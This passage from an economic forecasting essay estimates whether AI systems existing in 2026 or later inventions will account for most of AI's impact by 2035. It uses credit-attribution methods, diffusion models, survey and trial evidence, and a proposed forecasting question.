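| Order of arrival | Credit to existing systems | Credit to later inventions |
|---|---|---|
| Existing systems first | 10 | 20 |
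| Later inventions first | 30 | 0 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 20 | 10 |

*Shapley values* (Sempere, 2019) recommends the rule to people who work for charities or give to them. The usual alternative credits each contributor with what would be lost without it. In the example, all 30 would be lost without existing systems and 20 without later inventions, so the credits add up to 50 rather than 30. The credits can also be too small. Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz invented calculus at about the same time, so the world would have had it from one without the other, and this method gives neither any credit. Shapley values always add up to the total, and they give each man half.

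Many cases in AI will resemble calculus, since a 2031 model will often take over a task that a 2026 model could have done. Suppose later AI would add 25 by itself, existing systems 10, and both together 30. The frozen-progress estimate for later AI is still 20, or 67 percent of the total, but its Shapley value is now 22.5, or 75 percent. Compared with the frozen-progress estimate, the Shapley value therefore gives a smaller share to later inventions that need the old systems and can give a larger share to those that replace them. Most successor systems replace older ones, so the 33 percent in the first example is a special case.

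Shapley values also depend on what counts as one contributor. In one of Sempere's examples, a charity sends vaccination reminders to people in an Indian state. The charity gets credit for 250,000 vaccinations if the government counts as one contributor, but about 45,000 if it counts as ten agencies that are all needed. Similarly, if the later inventions in the first example were counted as two inventions, both essential, their combined share would rise from 33 to 44 percent. With ten it would be 61 percent. This is a real weakness for a forecast about inventions, because there is no obvious way to count them.

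In *Causal Attribution Bounds*, Weitze (2025) argues that no single division of credit is correct. He credits each cause with the effect it has by itself, accepts any division of what the causes produce jointly, and recommends reporting the whole range. In the first example, later inventions could get anywhere from 0 to 67 percent of the credit. In the second, where later AI can replace existing systems, the range is narrower, at 67 to 83 percent.

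Weitze also discusses causes that help bring about other causes, as when AI does AI research. If a 2026 model finds a new method in 2028, some credit arguably belongs to the model for starting the chain and some to the method for producing the final effect. A frozen-progress estimate gives all the credit to the method, because the method would not exist if progress had stopped.

The frozen-progress estimate is the right choice for someone who wants to know how different the 2030s would be if AI stopped improving, or who must decide whether to plan around the products now on sale. Shapley values suit dividing rewards when neither side should gain from having arrived first or last, as in a contract between the owner of an old model and the inventor of a memory system for it. Weitze's range is best for showing other people how much depends on the choice of method. He adds that anyone making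 a decision should, where possible, compare the results of the options directly instead of relying on shares. The calculations below use frozen-progress credit, because the forecast is about how much the decade's impact depends on further invention.

### A model with three inputs

P is the potential value of existing systems, which comes from the frozen-progress estimate. The potential value that each later year's AI adds is d. F(a) is the share of its potential value that a technology has reached at the age of a years, and it depends on the delays between invention and use. AI's impact in year t is then:

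*impact = P × F(t − 2026) + the sum of d × F(t − v) for every year v from 2027 to t − 1*

The part before the plus sign belongs to existing systems, and the part after it to everything later.

In 2035 existing systems will be nine years old, and the eight yearly additions will be one to eight years old. If every technology spread instantly, existing systems would contribute P and the additions 8d, so the additions would overtake existing systems once d exceeded 12.5 percent of P. If adoption grows in proportion to age, existing systems contribute 9P and the additions (8 + 7 + 6 + 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1)d, or 36d, which raises the threshold to 25 percent. Adoption might also start slowly and speed up, as it did for electricity in factories. If it grows with the square of age, the threshold is about 40 percent.

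| How adoption grows | Threshold for d if additions start in 2027 | Threshold for d if additions start in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Instantly | 12.5% of P | 20% of P |
| In proportion to age | 25% of P | 60% of P |
| With the square of age | 40% of P | 147% of P |

Slow diffusion holds back existing systems as well as new ones, so it doesn't imply that existing systems will dominate the 2030s. Suppose full adoption takes 40 years instead of 10. A nine-year-old technology then reaches 22.5 percent of its potential instead of 90 percent, and a four-year-old one reaches 10 percent instead of 40. AI's impact in 2035 is a quarter as large, but existing systems have the same share of it. Existing systems do benefit from being older. At a steady pace of adoption, this exactly doubles the threshold, because the additions are on average half their age.

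By contrast, a long wait before anyone can use an invention raises the threshold. If nothing happens for three years and adoption then grows steadily, the threshold rises to 40 percent. With a five-year wait it is 67 percent, and with an eight-year wait, which is realistic for drugs, the additions contribute nothing by 2035. A pause in invention has a similar effect. If the additions start in 2030, five years of them are set against nine years of adoption, and the threshold under steady adoption rises from 25 to 60 percent.

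The threshold also depends on the forecast year. With steady adoption and additions from 2027, it is 67 percent for 2030 and about 17 percent for 2039, as long as existing systems are still spreading then. If d is around a third of P, existing systems would therefore lead at the start of the decade and later AI would lead at the end.

### Three illustrative cases

The first case assumes that today's AI is already very useful and improves slowly, so P is 20 percent of output and d is 2. With steady adoption, existing systems contribute 20 × 9 = 180 in 2035 and later AI contributes 2 × 36 = 72, so later AI accounts for 29 percent of the impact.

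The second case resembles Patel's view in 2025. Existing systems are worth only 5, little changes for several years, and then in 2032 somebody invents a method worth 30. By 2035 that method is three years old, so it counts for 90, compared with 45 for existing systems. It accounts for 67 percent of the impact, although most of its potential is still unused.

In the third case, P and d are both 10, so each year adds as much potential as all the AI up to 2026. Later AI then accounts for 80 percent of AI's impact in the 2030s.

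If full adoption takes ten years, AI's total impact in 2035 is about 25 percent of output in the first case, 14 percent in the second and 45 percent in the third. Later AI accounts for most of the impact in the second case, where the total is smallest, so expecting a small impact is no reason to assume that most of it will come from existing systems.

These cases leave out the experience firms already had with AI and the speed at which existing products can be upgraded. Firms were learning to use AI for several years before December 2026, which might count as a head start for existing systems. If that head start is worth three years, existing systems will in effect be 12 years old in 2035. Upgrades favor newer models, because a better model added to an existing product reaches the people who already use it. If upgrades were instant, a 2033 model would be as widely used in 2035 as the product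 it went into, and each addition would count nine times instead of between one and eight. The table assumes that full adoption takes at least 12 years, so existing systems get the full benefit of the head start.

| Case | Later AI's share in 2035 | With a three-year head start for existing systems | If half of each addition arrives as an upgrade | If all of it does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P 20, d 2 | 29% | 23% | 38% | 44% |
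| P 5, one invention worth 30 in 2032 | 67% | 60% | 80% | 86% |
| P 10, d 10 | 80% | 75% | 86% | 89% |

Neither change moves any case across the 50 percent line. Upgrades have the larger effect, especially in the first case, where later AI's share comes close to half. That case would cross the line if all additions arrived as upgrades and d were at least 2.5 percent of output a year instead of 2.

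### From uncertain inputs to a probability

Nobody knows P, d or F well enough to rely on one case. A forecaster can instead give each input several possible values, attach a probability to each value, work out whether later AI leads in each combination, and add up the probabilities of the combinations in which it does. With many possible values this is best done by computer, but three for each input are enough to show the method.

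For the models of late 2026, P was estimated at about 6 percent after allowing for bottlenecks. Successor systems were estimated to add another 11 points by 2033, and new AI methods about 5 after allowing for the chance that they don't arrive. Together, these additions come to a little over 2 points a year. Suppose, then, that P is 3, 6 or 12 percent and d is 1, 2 or 4 points a year, with a 50 percent chance of each middle value and a 25 percent chance of each of the others. If P and d are independent, d is most likely to be a third of P, but it could be as low as a twelfth of P or as high as four-thirds.

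| How adoption grows | Chance of this pattern | Threshold for d | Chance that d exceeds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly through quick upgrades | 25% | 12.5% of P | 94% |
| In proportion to age | 50% | 25% of P | 69% |
| With the square of age | 25% | 40% of P | 31% |

The weighted average of 66 percent assumes no runaway progress in AI research, an assumption with a 70 percent chance of holding. In the other 30 percent of cases, later AI would very probably account for most of AI's impact by 2035, though slow adoption could still prevent this, so 90 percent seems fair. The combined forecast is 0.7 × 66 + 0.3 × 90, or about 73 percent.

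That is the chance that later AI supplies more than half of the impact in 2035 if successor systems count as not yet invented (the loose reading). Later AI's share of the impact is a different figure. It is 57 percent with the middle inputs and steady adoption, so later AI would probably supply more than half, but only narrowly.

The strict reading counts successor systems as already invented, so only new methods and other new inventions can tip the answer to yes. Suppose a new AI method worth 9 points first works in 2032. With steady adoption, it would supply 20 percent of the impact in 2035, and one that first worked in 2028 would supply 36 percent. Without runaway progress, a new method would have to be worth far more than 9 points to supply most of the impact, so the chance of that is perhaps 10 percent. Runaway progress, which has a 30 percent chance, would probably produce new methods.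 If they had a 70 percent chance of supplying most of the impact in that case, the overall chance would be 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 70, or 28 percent. AI-assisted inventions hardly change this figure for 2035, because most of those outside software take too long to reach people.

The strict forecast depends more on the probability of runaway progress than the loose one does. Raising that probability from 15 to 50 percent moves the strict forecast from 19 to 40 percent, but the loose one only from 70 to 78 percent. A forecaster who adopts the strict reading therefore has to take a position on self-improving AI, which can mostly be ignored under the loose reading.

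The inputs aren't really independent. If tight bottlenecks reduced P and d by the same proportion, keeping d at a third of P, the figure for a world without runaway progress would be 75 percent instead of 66. A constant d also leaves out the effects of investment. In Epoch AI's much larger model, *GATE* (2025), extra output from AI pays for more chips and research, which automate more work and raise output again. Very useful existing systems would then lead to larger later additions, so a high P is weaker evidence for existing systems than it seems. *GATE* also includes the costs of expanding quickly, and an option in which investors are unsure how much work more computing power will automate, which could make them spend less.

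### A detailed economic model of 2030

Korinek and colleagues, in a paper the Anthropic Institute published in September 2026, model three scenarios in which AI affects only cognitive occupations, such as management, sales and office work. They calculate the productivity gain with roughly the same multiplication as in task accounting, with labor's share at 60 percent.

| | Mid-2026 | Modest, 2030 | Substantial, 2030 | Extreme, 2030 |
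|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of work AI affects | 14% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work done with AI | 10% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain on each use | 35–57% | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Output compared with no AI | | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Total factor productivity compared with no AI | | +0.7% | +3.1% | +13.4% |
| Existing systems' share of the productivity gain | | 70% | 36% | 16% |

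The last row, which is not from the paper, assumes that people use AI as much as in each 2030 column but that AI can do only what it could in mid-2026. In the substantial scenario, for example, the share of work AI affects and the gain from each use both rise after 2026. Without those increases, only 36 percent of the productivity gain would remain. Existing systems account for a smaller share of AI's impact in the scenarios where that impact is larger by 2030.

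These shares for existing systems are probably too low. Korinek and colleagues base the 14 percent on the tasks for which people were already using Claude in late 2025. Tasks with little use count as zero, and use that only assists a worker counts as half. People use models for less than the models can do, as Mollick's capability overhang implies. If existing systems could already help with 20 percent of work, their share would be 52 percent in the substantial scenario but still only about 23 percent in the extreme scenario.

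AI's small effect on invention surprised the economists. In their model, the stock of ideas, meaning the knowledge that makes all labor more productive, is only 0.07 percent higher by 2030 than without AI in the modest scenario, 0.20 percent in the substantial one and 0.61 percent in the extreme one. Research gets the same share of national income with or without AI, so AI increases research only by making the economy richer. Ideas also get harder to find as they accumulate. In the extreme scenario, the extra research would take decades to raise the stock of ideas by about 10 percent.

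This supports a low share for AI-assisted inventions in the early 2030s, but it is not evidence against new AI methods, because discoveries in the model never improve AI. The model includes the effects of self-improving AI only through the assumed rise in the gain from each use. Korinek and colleagues call the innovation effects "likely a lower bound" for this reason. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, a plain-language companion to the paper, acknowledges that more than one reviewer thought the economists might be underestimating how much AI could speed up technological progress. Other reviewers thought the extreme scenario was better read as a thought experiment, and some thought the modest one understated what the data already showed.

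Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios, but they asked 10,980 American adults in August 2026 what they expected. The median respondent thought AI would be able to do six of eight listed tasks as well as a professional by 2030, and that people would use it for 40 percent of what it could do. When the economists put each person's answers into the model, the median result was output 8.6 percent higher than without AI, close to the substantial scenario. The median inputs imply that existing systems would supply only about a quarter of the productivity gain. The public seems to expect most of the impact to come from AI that doesn't exist yet, although the economists didn't ask about this directly.

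The analysis stops at 2030, largely because it leaves out robots. Even the oldest of the later models will have been in use for only three years by then, so the shares for later AI should be higher by the mid-2030s if AI keeps improving.

### What economists expect from more capable AI

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, asked people for forecasts instead of building a model. Between October 2025 and February 2026 they surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and policy organizations, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average. Participants first forecast economic growth without assuming any particular level of AI capability, then forecast it again assuming each of three levels in 2030.

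With slow progress, AI in 2030 can do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day. With moderate progress, it can do almost all of those that take five days. With rapid progress, it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. AI counts as able to do a task only if it does it as cheaply and reliably as a person.

| Level of AI in 2030 | Economists' average probability | Their median forecast of annual growth, 2025–29 |
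|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 38.6% | 2.0% |
| Moderate progress | 47.4% | 2.6% |
| Rapid progress | 14.0% | 3.3% |

The AI of December 2026 is already close to the slow scenario in software, with a time horizon of up to 27 hours, though robots lag behind and reliability is doubtful. The scenario is therefore a rough stand-in for existing systems. Economists forecast growth of 2.0 percent in this scenario, no higher than the usual forecasts by governments and banks. The economists apparently expected AI at that level to add almost nothing to growth before 2030, and nearly all of AI's extra growth in the other two scenarios to depend on better AI. The comparison is loose, because the usual forecasts may already include some growth from AI.

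Even rapid progress had a modest effect in these forecasts. Five years of growth at 3.3 percent leave the economy about 6.5 percent larger than five years at 2.0 percent. That is a fifth of the effect in the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, although Karger and colleagues describe more capable AI and include robots. Differences in how much people use AI don't seem to explain the gap. Economists expected generative AI to assist with 24 percent of working hours by 2030 if progress was rapid, not far below the 30 percent of tasks that AI does in the extreme scenario. They must have expected much less from each hour of use, or expected other problems to cancel the gain. In their written explanations, they mentioned delays in adoption, an aging population, trade wars, and shortages of energy and chips.

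Economists disagreed much more about the effects of capable AI than about whether it would arrive. Karger and colleagues broke down the variation in the 2030 growth forecasts. About 84 percent came from each economist's own uncertainty, 16.1 percent from disagreement about growth at a given level of AI, and 0.3 percent from disagreement about which level would arrive. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) collects published estimates, such as an extra 1.5 points a year from Goldman Sachs and 2.8 from the economists Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek. Cunningham had written that forecasters disagreed mainly about the future of AI, "not about the economics."

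Economists disagreed about AI progress despite the 0.3 percent figure. A quarter of them gave slow progress a chance of 17 percent or less, and another quarter gave it 60 percent or more. This disagreement made little difference to their growth forecasts because they expected similar growth at every level of progress. Some of the 16.1 percent may also be hidden disagreement about AI, since two people could read the same description of rapid progress and picture quite different machines. Karger and colleagues think this effect is small. They also suggest that participants may have relied too heavily on the historical growth figures in the survey.

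Disagreement about AI's effects matters less for a forecast of shares than for a forecast of growth. An economist who thinks firms waste half of what AI offers will halve the impact of old and new AI alike, which leaves later AI's share unchanged. Such obstacles change the share only if they affect old and new AI differently, for instance if new AI depends on robots that take years to build. Doubling the yearly additions in the middle case above, however, raises later AI's share from 57 to 73 percent. The pace of AI progress therefore has a large effect on whether existing systems or later ones dominate the 2030s, although it had almost no effect on economists' disagreement about growth.

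## Evidence that should change the forecast

An observation should change the forecast only if it is more likely under one answer than under the other. Fast adoption and strong productivity growth mostly fail this test. For example, a surge in American productivity in 2031 would look the same in the statistics whether firms had reorganized around the models of 2026 or were using much better models from 2030.

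### The latest productivity figures

Output per hour in American businesses outside farming rose at an annual rate of 3.6 percent in the third quarter of 2026, up from 1.4 percent the quarter before, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). No technology spreads fast enough to explain a jump like that. Productivity rose 2.1 percent over the full year, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. The bureau's *Productivity and Costs* (2026) gives 2.1 percent as the average both since late 2019 and since 1947.

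Growth looks strong only compared with the weak years before the pandemic. *Productivity-Driven Growth Confronts Elevated Inflation* (Li, 2026) compares three periods for the whole business sector.

| Period | Labor productivity growth a year | Total factor productivity growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1996–2004 | 3.3% | 2.0% |
| 2005–2022 | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Early 2023 to mid-2026 | 2.5% | 0.7% |

Labor productivity growth rose by one percentage point after 2022, but total factor productivity, the part economists usually credit to better technology, accounts for only 0.2 points of the increase. Investment and heavier use of workers and equipment contributed 1.3 points a year, nearly twice as much as before. Among the four industries that use AI most, Li found that professional services added more to national productivity growth than before the pandemic, but information, finance and education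 did not.

Economists disagree about how much AI contributed to the productivity pickup. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) think most of the pickup began before generative AI spread. Jason Furman, a Harvard economist and former White House adviser, told the Chinese business outlet Yicai in July 2026 that AI may have added about half a percentage point in total since 2019. That would be about a thirtieth of the roughly 14 percent rise in productivity over the period. Ilian Mihov of INSEAD, a business school, told Yicai that AI had raised productivity in some fields, but that no "AI miracle" explained the national gains of 2024 and 2025. He added that total factor productivity had been falling in 2026. But the San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* describes a similar gap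 between the two measures during the 1990s technology boom, before its full benefits became clear, so the weak figures are poor evidence that AI won't matter.

These economists disagree only about how much of the gain came from AI and how much came from everything else. They could settle that and still not know how much came from the models of any particular year.

AI also affects output through spending. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman (2026) uses the Federal Reserve's economic model to estimate that building data centers has raised output by about 0.3 percent, or 0.6 percent including the accompanying stock market boom. Share prices depend partly on the profits investors expect from future models, so AI that nobody has built yet may already be raising output a little. That would make total output an even worse guide to what existing systems can do.

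Existing systems could plausibly raise output by at most 30 percent over ten years, or about 2.7 percentage points a year. Several years of AI-driven growth well above that rate would be evidence that most of the impact comes from AI not yet invented. In Anton Korinek's scenarios, existing systems account for a smaller share of the gain when growth is faster. He expects the next year or two to show how quickly AI is improving and spreading, according to Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy*. Other economic shocks could hide the early signs, though.

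Adoption figures are even less useful. In March 2026 Anthropic raised its estimate of how long use per person would take to even out across American states, from 2–5 years to 5–9 years. If AI is spreading more slowly, that delays the impact of old and new models alike and barely changes each group's share of the total.

### Test 1: the gain from one unchanged model

A company could give some of its workers one AI model, keep the model's weights fixed for five years, and compare their output every six months with that of similar workers who have no AI. If existing systems will supply most of AI's impact, the gain in output should keep growing as people redesign their jobs, for example from 10 percent in 2027 to 30 percent in 2031. If the model itself limits the gain, it should level off within months, perhaps at 12 percent, which would be evidence that most of the impact will come from later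 AI.

The models of late 2026 are too new for anyone to have run this test on them. *Learning curves* (Anthropic, 2026) provides the closest evidence. It uses one week of data from February to compare people who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier with newer users. The experienced users' conversations succeeded about 5 percentage points more often. The difference was 3 points within the same narrow kind of task, and 4 points after also allowing for the model, the country and the type of use, so better models or easier tasks don't fully explain it. But Claude itself judged which conversations had succeeded. People who got little out of Claude had also probably left, so the experienced group may have been better at using AI from the start.

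*From Model Design to Organizational Design* (2025) describes a large study in which regular users of an AI assistant spent 31 percent less time on email, while time spent in meetings did not change significantly over six months. A person can answer email faster alone, but shortening a meeting requires everyone in it to agree. If most of the remaining gains also require a group to agree, a study would have to run for years to find them.

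Even a long trial of an old model could mislead. Its participants would use newer models at home and bring the techniques they learned to work, and programmers would keep improving the software around the old model. Researchers could freeze the software for half of the group, but they couldn't stop people from learning elsewhere.

### Test 2: old models against new ones

The most direct comparison is between similar organizations, some of which keep a 2026 model while others get the newest one each year. The gap in their output should stay small if existing systems can produce most of the impact, and widen with every release if later AI matters more.

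In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) had more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers do tasks that took about 26 minutes on average, either unaided or with one of 13 language models. Each year of progress in the models cut the time by 8 percent. In METR's pilot trial, by contrast, people worked 1.8 times as fast with a newer model as with an older one on a programming task, so the gain from a newer model depends heavily on the work.

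On analytical tasks, experts gave unaided people an average grade of 3.5 out of 7 and people with AI about 4.3, whether the model was weak or strong. Yet the best models averaged more than 6 when they worked alone, because people improved the weak models' drafts but made the strong models' drafts worse. A firm whose staff rewrote everything might therefore see almost no improvement in quality from a new model, while a firm that left the same tasks to the model would see a large one. Legal work may be different. *From Model Design to Organizational Design* reports that OpenAI's o1-preview improved the quality of work on most legal tasks in a 2025 trial, after earlier studies of GPT-4 found more modest gains.

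Merali also projects the results onto the whole economy, and the projection can support either answer. People with AI completed 81 percent more work per minute on average. If tasks keep getting 8 percent quicker each year, the gain reaches 175 percent after five years, which Merali uses as the average for a decade. Using Acemoglu's values for the other inputs, Merali estimates that productivity would rise by 0.199 × 1.75 × 0.57, or about 20 percent. If the gain stayed at 81 percent, the same formula would give 9 percent, so later models would supply slightly more than half of the 20 percent.

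This assumes that people who work faster produce proportionally more. If they only do the same work in less time, a 175 percent gain saves 64 percent of their time, and an 81 percent gain saves 45 percent. The projected rise in productivity then falls to about 7 percent with progress and 5 percent without it, and later models account for only 30 percent of the total. So a forecaster needs to know both how fast staff finish a task and what their organization does with the time saved.

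Users also adapt to the model they have. In *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (2024), people wrote instructions for one of two image generators, DALL-E 2 or its successor, DALL-E 3. The researchers then ran each group's instructions on the other model. Instructions written for DALL-E 2 produced better results on DALL-E 3, and instructions written for DALL-E 3 did better still, but they gave no benefit on DALL-E 2. A comparison made in the first week after a release would miss much of the newer model's advantage.

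All these studies are about individuals doing short tasks. Comparing organizations without randomizing which models they use is risky, because the ones that keep old models differ in other ways. A bank whose security department takes two years to approve a model is probably slow to change everything else too. Randomly assigning models to branches of the same bank would avoid this problem.

### Test 3: where the money goes

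Spending is easier to observe than productivity. The useful measure is the share of each year's AI spending that goes to models more than, say, three years old. If existing systems are good enough for most jobs, many customers should stay with them once they become cheap. Otherwise, spending should keep moving to new releases, as it mostly has so far.

But customers will often switch even when they gain little. Suppose a firm pays $100,000 a year for a 2026 model that saves it $1 million. In 2029 it moves to a model that costs $50,000 and saves $1.05 million. All of its spending has moved to later AI, but its net gain has risen by only 11 percent. Some customers will have to switch because AI companies withdraw old models. Continued spending on old models is therefore much stronger evidence than a shift to newer ones.

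The answer also depends on whose spending is counted. Carollo and colleagues cite data from the payments company Ramp in which fewer than 6 percent of businesses use the platforms associated with open models, which anyone can download. On marketplaces such as OpenRouter, whose customers are heavier and more expert users, open models' share has recently grown a lot. A firm that runs a downloaded model on its own computers pays no AI company, so an old model could be heavily used without appearing in the spending figures.

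### Test 4: learning on the job

Patel predicted in 2025 that AI's usefulness will jump when models can learn from experience. That ability is the most important thing to watch on the strict reading, which doesn't count bigger models as new. A good example of what to measure, from the essay *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* (around the start of 2025), is whether an AI gets better at selling a particular product over 500 sales pitches.

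A company could run two copies of the same model, letting one keep what it learns and erasing the other's memory every week. If only the first keeps improving for six months, the product can learn on the job. If managers soon give it whole jobs that they had kept for people, the lack of this ability was holding AI back, which favors later inventions as the main source of AI's impact. If it improves but managers still have someone check every pitch, trust and habit matter more, and the invention will take longer to have an effect.

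Product announcements will be a poor guide to whether AI systems have begun to learn on the job. A "memory" feature may only save notes, which existing systems can already do, and an assistant may seem to learn because its maker has quietly replaced the model. The absence of such learning would not by itself show that progress has stalled. According to the essay, fast progress toward AGI would require at least one breakthrough a year as important as reasoning models, probably including continuous learning. The essay also listed superhuman scores on FrontierMath as a sign of fast progress, and models had reached 94 percent on that test by September 2026, before they could learn on the job. This is some evidence that successor systems can improve a great deal without that ability.

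### Test 5: a slowdown or a pause

If developers ran out of ideas, or governments stopped them from training stronger models, forecasters could observe how much AI's impact grows without further progress. It should keep growing for years if the models already on sale are powerful enough and firms are merely slow to use them, but level off much sooner if each gain depends on the next model.

Furman expects it to keep growing. He told Yicai that people use only a small part of what current models can do, and that this would be true even if the models never improved. He thinks perhaps 10 percent of firms have worked out how to use AI well, while most haven't seriously tried and some are less productive for now because they have hired people to experiment with it. He expects many of these firms to catch up.

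But a pause would also lower investment and share prices. Furman estimates that if the data center boom ended and the stock gains disappeared, output would fall by roughly as much as they had raised it, and faster. Total output might therefore fall in the first year of a pause even as existing systems became more useful. Hours of AI use and output per hour in ordinary firms would be better measures, although a recession would distort those too.

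The date a pause begins also matters. If one began in 2030 and there was a long period of growth afterwards, that would show that people can get more out of the models of 2030, but it would be only indirect evidence about the models of 2026.

### How far one result should move the forecast

Suppose a forecaster sees a 60 percent chance that later inventions will supply most of AI's impact in 2035. In 2030 a large trial finds that offices using a 2026 model produce at least 20 percent less than offices using the newest one. The forecaster thinks this result had a 50 percent chance if later inventions will supply most of the impact and a 20 percent chance if they won't.

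Before the trial, there was a 0.6 × 0.5 = 30 percent chance that later inventions would dominate and the trial would show a large gap. There was a 0.4 × 0.2 = 8 percent chance that they wouldn't dominate and the trial would still show one. The trial did show a large gap, so the probability that later inventions will dominate is now 30 out of 38, or 79 percent.

If the trial finds no such gap, the probability falls to 48 percent. The table shows the same calculation for the two forecasts from the previous section.

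| Starting forecast | If the trial finds a large gap | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 60% (example) | 79% | 48% |
| 73% (loose reading) | 87% | 63% |
| 28% (strict reading) | 49% | 20% |

The last row gives the trial too much weight, because larger models built the old way might account for the whole gap. On the strict reading, the chances of a large gap under the two answers should be closer together, perhaps 50 percent if the answer is yes and 35 percent if it is no. A large gap would then raise the forecast only from 28 percent to 36. A strong year for productivity might have a 50 percent chance under either answer, in which case it would not change the forecast.

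It's also easy to count the same evidence twice. A second result with the same odds would raise the probability from 79 to 90 percent only if it were independent of the first. If one very good model both widens the gap in the trial and attracts most of the spending, tests 2 and 3 have largely measured the same event.

### A question for 2035

A forecasting question needs terms that leave little to argue about afterwards. One that would separate the two answers is: *In 2035, will a 2026 AI model give workers less than half of the productivity gain that they get from the newest models?*

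| Item | Rule |
|---|---|
| Closing date | December 31, 2035 |
| Data source | Randomized trials registered with the American Economic Association, with results published in 2034 or 2035 |
| Trials that qualify | At least 500 people doing their ordinary jobs for three months, in three groups: no AI, a 2026 model, and a model less than a year old |
| Cut-off for the old model | Weights released by December 31, 2026, with no training since |
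| Software around the models | Any that is available at the time of the trial, for both AI groups |
| Answer | Yes if the old model's gain is less than half of the new model's gain in the median trial |
| Unclear cases | Leave out any trial whose model can't be dated; cancel the question if fewer than three trials remain |

Suppose people without AI produce 100 units, people with the old model produce 120, and people with the newest model produce 150. The old model then accounts for 20 of the 50 extra units, or 40 percent, and the trial counts toward yes. Researchers would probably have to use a downloadable model for the 2026 group, since the closed ones may no longer be on sale.

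The question could be canceled, because by 2035 few employers may be willing to take AI away from a third of the people in a trial. It settles only the loose reading, and it leaves out drugs and other inventions that AI helps to make. It also doesn't account for how slowly firms adopt new models. That omission favors later AI, so the chance of a yes should be somewhat above the 73 percent forecast for the economy as a whole. About 80 percent seems reasonable.

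Three better-known questions are easier to settle, but none distinguishes the contribution of the 2026 models from that of later ones. A question opened in 2020 on the forecasting site Metaculus asks when somebody will announce the first general AI system, which has to pass a two-hour Turing test and assemble a model car, among other things. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel has asked how AI's impact by 2040 will compare with that of earlier technologies. Moll's bet depends on whether output per person ever rises by 15 percent in a year. The survey by Karger and colleagues comes closest to making the distinction, because it asked for growth forecasts at three levels of AI progress, but only the forecasts for the level that occurs can be scored.

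A question about official productivity growth would be the simplest to settle and a useful companion, because it would show whether AI's impact was large at all. It would have to name the exact data release, because the estimates are revised. In early 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics raised its estimate of yearly growth since 2019 from 2.0 to 2.2 percent, mostly because it had revised down the number of hours people worked. By August the estimate was down to 2.1 percent.
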